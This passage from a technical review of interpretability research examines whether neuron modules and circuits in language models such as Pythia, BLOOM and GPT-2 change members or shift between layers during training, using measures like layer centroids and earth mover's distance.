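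The heads and MLP blocks mostly stayed in the circuit, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much. Both changed less as accuracy improved. Some of this difference follows from the definition of a circuit, because a block with twenty important connections stays in the circuit even if it loses nineteen. The result still suggests fine-tuning can teach a new skill largely by changing how existing components work together, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons inside the MLP blocks remained important.

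The training method also seems to affect how much of a circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, when training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit and more of its attention heads. With supervised fine-tuning, the model improved faster on the new task but forgot more of its earlier skills. The reinforcement-learning model also learned less of the new task, which could explain part of the difference.

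*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports the same contrast for crosscoder features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were almost absent from the original model, while reinforcement learning produced few. Neither study followed individual neurons. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always change a model less than other methods do. One earlier study summarised in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found stronger and less concentrated activity after reinforcement learning, and weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO.

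The same summary describes work in which DPO changed a model's behaviour by bypassing an ability learned in pre-training without removing it. A module could therefore keep its neurons, and even its ability to perform the task, while having less influence on the model's answers.

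## Whether modules move between layers

A neuron can't change layers, so a module moves only when neurons in other layers replace some of its members. If the new neurons are in the same layers as the ones they replace, the module stays where it was.

Li and Li describe a module's position by its layer centroid, the mean layer number of the neurons on its roster. For a roster of fixed size, the shift in the centroid is

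$$\Delta C = T\,(\bar{\ell}_{\text{in}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{out}})$$

where $T$ is turnover, $\bar{\ell}_{\text{in}}$ is the mean layer of the neurons that join and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{out}}$ is the mean layer of those that leave. If 30% of the members give way to neurons five layers deeper on average, the centroid moves 1.5 layers deeper.

### The two-layer test in Pythia-410M

Li and Li define migration as a shift of at least two layers in a roster's centroid. They found none in the 117 early training cases they also used for their turnover test. For the winner pair, agreement with regular and irregular nouns, the centroid stayed between 0.51 and 1.16. At least 96.3% of the members lay in shallow layers, apparently layers 0 to 7 of the model's 24.

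The 117 negative results add little to the finding on turnover. Retention from one step to the next never fell below 72.7% in these cases, so turnover was at most 27.3%. By the formula, a two-layer shift would have required newcomers to be at least 7.3 layers away, on average, from the neurons they replaced. That could hardly happen in a module with almost all its members in the shallow layers. The test could also detect only shifts toward deeper layers here, because a centroid near layer 1 can't move two layers shallower.

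The range of the centroid is better evidence. The centroid moved by at most 0.65 layers between any two steps, however far apart, so many small shifts did not add up to a large one. But 0.65 layers is not negligible for a module this close to the input. The centroid could shift that far if neurons one layer deeper replaced about 640 of the 983 members, or if neurons ten layers deeper replaced 64.

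The lowest centroids also conflict with Li and Li's finding that 39% to 45% of the winners' rosters lie in layer 0, a share they describe as nearly constant. The other members lie in layer 1 or deeper, so the centroid should be at least 0.55. A centroid of 0.51 requires at least 49% of the members to be in layer 0. Either the share grew during training, or some of the centroids describe a different set, such as the neurons common to both tasks.

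For the adjective task, the centroid fell from 7.9 to 3.7 by step 85. This fall of 4.2 layers is more than twice the threshold, yet Li and Li record no migration for this task either. The two results are compatible only if the test compares neighbouring steps, since the average fall over some 84 steps was 0.05 layers per step. Over the whole period, the adjective roster did move towards the input. Only 9.5% of its members at step 1 were still in it at step 85, so the newcomers were on average about 4.6 layers shallower than the neurons they replaced.

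The centroid could have fallen without a working module moving. The model had barely begun to learn the task at the time of the early roster, and irrelevant neurons pull a roster's centroid towards the middle of the network. No neuron in layer 0 can be on the adjective roster, so random members would have a mean layer of 12. If the relevant neurons lay around layer 2 throughout, a roster with 59% random members would have a centroid of 7.9, and one with 17% random members would have a centroid of 3.7. The centroid would therefore fall by the observed amount as relevant neurons replaced random ones, even if no relevant neuron was replaced by one in another layer. Li and Li found that the task's later module lay in layers 1 to 3, which fits this explanation, but they did not test whether the deeper neurons on the early roster had any effect.

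### What the centroid misses

Two rosters can have the same centroid without sharing a layer. For example, a roster split evenly between layers 0 and 10 has a centroid of 5, as does one entirely in layer 5.

The earth mover's distance does distinguish them. It treats each roster as a pile of earth spread over the layers, and gives the average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. For layers in a fixed order, it is

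$$W(A,B) = \sum_{\ell} \left| F_A(\ell) - F_B(\ell) \right|$$

where $F_A(\ell)$ is the fraction of roster $A$ in layer $\ell$ or any earlier layer. In the example, $F$ for the split roster is 0.5 from layer 0 to layer 9. For the other roster, it is 0 up to layer 4 and 1 from layer 5. The two differ by 0.5 in each of ten layers, so the distance is 5 layers. Each half of the split roster has to travel five layers to reach layer 5, in opposite directions, and the centroid misses the change because the two movements cancel.

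The layer histograms (the share of members in each layer) also give the smallest turnover that could have produced the change, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two histograms. Any turnover beyond that minimum could have happened within layers.

| Change in the roster | Centroid shift | Earth mover's distance | Smallest possible turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in layer 5 → all in layer 7 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
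| Half in layer 0, half in layer 10 → all in layer 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| All in layer 0 → 90% in layer 0, 10% in layer 20 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| All in layer 5 → all in layer 5, with new members | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The third row would count as migration under the two-layer threshold, although 90% of the module is still in layer 0, because a few distant neurons can have a large effect on an average. In Li and Li's second run, more than 98% of the neurons shared by the two winners lay in layers 0 to 7, but the deepest shared neuron ranged from layer 3 to layer 19 across steps.

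A stronger test would record the whole histogram at each checkpoint, using a roster of fixed size drawn from a ranking of all the model's neurons. It would compare checkpoints at several distances, including the first with the last, so that it could detect slow movement that accumulates over training. It would also measure the noise at each checkpoint as the earth mover's distance between rosters from two draws of prompts, and would count a distance between checkpoints as migration only if it exceeded that noise.

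The noise would be greatest for short lists. Swapping one neuron for another ten layers away shifts the centroid by half a layer in a list of 20 neurons, but by about 0.01 layers in a list of 983.

Even this test would show only where the module is. To find out whether its function had moved too, researchers would have to disable the module's neurons layer by layer at both checkpoints and compare the damage. None of the studies discussed below combines all these steps, but several have measured depth over much longer stretches of training than Li and Li did.

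### Depth during the rest of pre-training

In OpenCoder, Wilam measured the depth of each Python construct as the mean layer of its profile, giving neurons with larger scores more weight. This measure doesn't depend on the 5% cutoff for a roster. He looked for the point in training after which a construct's depth changed by no more than the noise from redrawn prompts, and found one for 59 of the 169 constructs.

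No construct's set of neurons settled under his corrected rule, so for these 59 constructs the average depth became stable while neurons kept joining and leaving. This is the clearest evidence from a long training run that turnover can continue without a shift in average depth. Like the centroid, however, the average could hide a change in spread.

The other 110 constructs have no date for when their depth stopped changing. Some of their modules may never have moved a whole layer, because a depth that keeps drifting by slightly more than the noise would also have no date. In the 14 constructs where depth, the size of the response and its concentration in few neurons all stopped changing, they did so at different times and in no fixed order.

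Wilam also considered describing each construct by a single layer, but the choice of layer was unreliable. When he excluded the model's last layer from the analysis, the chosen layer changed for 41% of constructs. A study that tracked only the most important layer could therefore report that a construct had jumped across the network when two layers with similar scores had merely swapped ranks.

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B shows how Li and Li's two-layer threshold can miss an important change. The task of carrying the subject's number to the end of the phrase passed from heads in layer 15 to one in layer 13, while most of the neurons at the subject stayed. Weighted by Yao and colleagues' scores, the three main heads had a mean layer of about 14.9 at step 2,000 and 13.4 at the end of training. This shift of about 1.5 layers is too small to count as migration, although the head that led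 at first had lost nearly all its influence. The mean did not move further because another head in layer 15 still carried some of the information.

The move to layer 13 also allowed neurons in layers 14 and 15 to join the route. A shift of two layers or fewer can therefore matter a great deal in a 16-layer model. A threshold based on which components can read from which others would capture this better than a fixed number of layers.

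The circuit did not move in a single direction either. Its main head moved towards the input, while the neurons that became able to use the head's output lie near the end of the network. An average over the whole circuit would combine the two, but separate histograms for heads and neurons, and for the subject and the end of the phrase, would show them separately.

### Concept neurons in a multilingual model

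Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, measured how concept neurons are distributed across the layers of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers, which they number from 1. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that do not, then machine-translated them into the other languages. They scored each neuron by how well its strongest activation in a sentence predicts whether the concept is present. For every concept in every language, they made a histogram of the top 500 neurons by layer, then averaged the histograms.

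In the untrained model, the first layer already had the largest share of these neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank explain that a network with random weights can recognise a concept only by the words in the sentence, and this information is most directly available in the first layer. By step 1,000, the first layer's share had grown.

By step 100,000, the distribution had changed substantially. The early layers still had many concept neurons, but the share dipped at layer 10, peaked twice deeper in the network, and was low in the last layer. The distribution barely changed from then until step 400,000. BLOOM-7B1, a larger model, followed the same trends.

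This is better evidence of a change in location than a shift in a centroid would be, because it shows which layers gained and lost neurons. The change was moderate, though. The plotted shares range from roughly 2% to 8% per layer, and an even spread would put 4.2% in each.

The later stability is less informative about individual modules because the histogram averages over all concepts and languages. If the neurons for "earthquake" moved five layers deeper while those for "joy" moved five layers shallower, the average could stay the same. It could also stay the same if different neurons in the same layers replaced the 500 on a concept's list. Plotting a separate histogram for each concept and measuring how many neurons stay on each list would distinguish these cases.

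The early change also doesn't show one function moving from the first layer to deeper ones. Riemenschneider and Frank used text in a single language, such as Spanish, to find the top 500 neurons for a concept. They then set those neurons to their typical values for that concept and let the model write freely. With neurons found from Spanish text, the model wrote about the concept mainly in Spanish at step 10,000, but mostly in English at step 400,000. The later neurons therefore represented something less tied to the language of the original sentences than the early ones did.

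Languages also come to share more neurons during training. By late in training, two languages shared about one-sixth of their top 500 neurons for the same concept, or roughly 83, and much of the increase took place in layers 10 to 17. This increase is not in itself evidence that concept neurons migrate into the middle layers, because languages can share more neurons in a layer without the number of concept neurons there changing.

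### Sensitivity to syntax in whole layers

Another way to study location is to measure what each layer as a whole distinguishes. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, did this with 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences covering 13 kinds of syntax. They trained copies of GPT-2 Small from different random starting weights and saved checkpoints during training, up to about two billion tokens.

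The syntactic sensitivity index is based on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. For each pair, a layer's average activations on the ungrammatical sentence are subtracted from those on the grammatical one. A layer scores highly if these differences point in similar directions for pairs that test the same kind of syntax, and in different directions for pairs that test different kinds.

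Sensitivity stayed near zero in every layer for the first two million tokens and then increased, mostly in the middle and late layers. The location varied by construction. Sensitivity to ellipsis, as in "She can play the violin, and he can too", first stood out in the lower layers. Sensitivity to argument structure (the phrases a verb needs or allows) rose steeply in the middle layers. Sensitivity to agreement between determiners and nouns developed more slowly and peaked in the upper layers.

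Li and Li found neurons for determiner–noun agreement mainly in layers 0 and 1. The studies used different models and stages of training, and they measured different things. The residual stream accumulates the output of every layer, so neurons in early layers can contribute to a signal that is clearest near the output. A peak in layer 10 therefore doesn't mean that layer 10's own neurons produced the signal. The "neurons" that Duan and colleagues list are also not MLP hidden units. They count 9,216 in GPT-2 Small, which matches the 768 dimensions of its residual stream in each of 12 layers, whereas the model has 36,864 hidden units.

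The profiles don't show migration even at the level of layers. All layers started near zero and some became more sensitive than others, so sensitivity could peak in the upper layers without falling in the lower ones.

Duan and colleagues identify a critical period between 2 million and 16 million tokens, during which two copies of GPT-2 developed differently before they converged. But they report a divergence of −0.02 for the early phase and 0.19 for the late phase, which would mean the copies differed more later. The labels may be reversed or the measure may have an unusual sign, but as published, the test doesn't support an early period of divergence.

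There is stronger evidence that similar layers become sensitive in different copies of a model. The layer profiles of finished GPT-2 copies had a mean correlation of 0.98 with one another, compared with 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia. However, the most sensitive units in two copies overlapped by only 1.49%.

The low overlap is not evidence for or against turnover within a training run. Unit 300 in one copy has no special relation to unit 300 in a copy with different starting weights, so even two copies that work the same way could have few syntax-sensitive unit numbers in common. Two lists of about 467 units, the size that Duan and colleagues report for GPT-2, would share 5% by chance. The comparison does support the view that architecture and training strongly influence which layers become sensitive to syntax, but do not determine which units do.

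### Spreading to more layers

A module can also extend into new layers without leaving the old ones. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a modified transformer. In most layers, the model keeps only the 64 largest values in the residual stream and sets the others to zero. This makes individual dimensions of the stream easier to interpret but makes the model's predictions somewhat less accurate.

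Dimension 894 in a 24-layer version of this model responds to the word "work". When the researchers increased its value in layer 22 of the trained model, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned towards machinery and power plants. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the dimension responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but it later did so in nearly all layers.

A centroid would make a spread across layers look like a move. If a dimension responded in layers 0 to 5 at first and in layers 0 to 23 later, its mean layer would rise from 2.5 to 11.5, even though no layer had lost the response and the lower layers might matter as much as before. A histogram of counts, not shares, would show that higher layers had been added to the lower ones.

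The example also concerns a dimension of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. Once a lower layer writes to dimension 894, later layers can carry the value forward even if they have no neurons that detect "work". The spread may therefore reflect a signal that persists through more layers, perhaps because it became large enough to stay among the top 64. Takahashi and colleagues traced only this dimension in detail, and they chose it for its clear role in the trained model, so the example doesn't show how common such spreading is.

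### Movement after pruning

A function can move to other layers after its neurons are removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned neurons associated with particular concepts from trained models and then retrained the models. Performance recovered quickly, and some concepts returned in earlier layers and in neurons that had already responded to related concepts.

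This shows that other layers can take over, but not that they do so when the original neurons remain. After pruning, the model can recover only by using different neurons. In ordinary training, it can keep using the original ones, and further training can strengthen them. Researchers could retrain an unpruned copy on the same text for the same number of steps and compare the two models' layer histograms to separate the effect of pruning from that of extra training.

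Severe disruption without pruning is an intermediate case. In one run of Pythia-410M, all 12 leading agreement neurons dropped off the list after a loss spike. Comparing their layers with those of the 30 neurons on the final list would show whether the module had also moved to different layers or had only changed its members.
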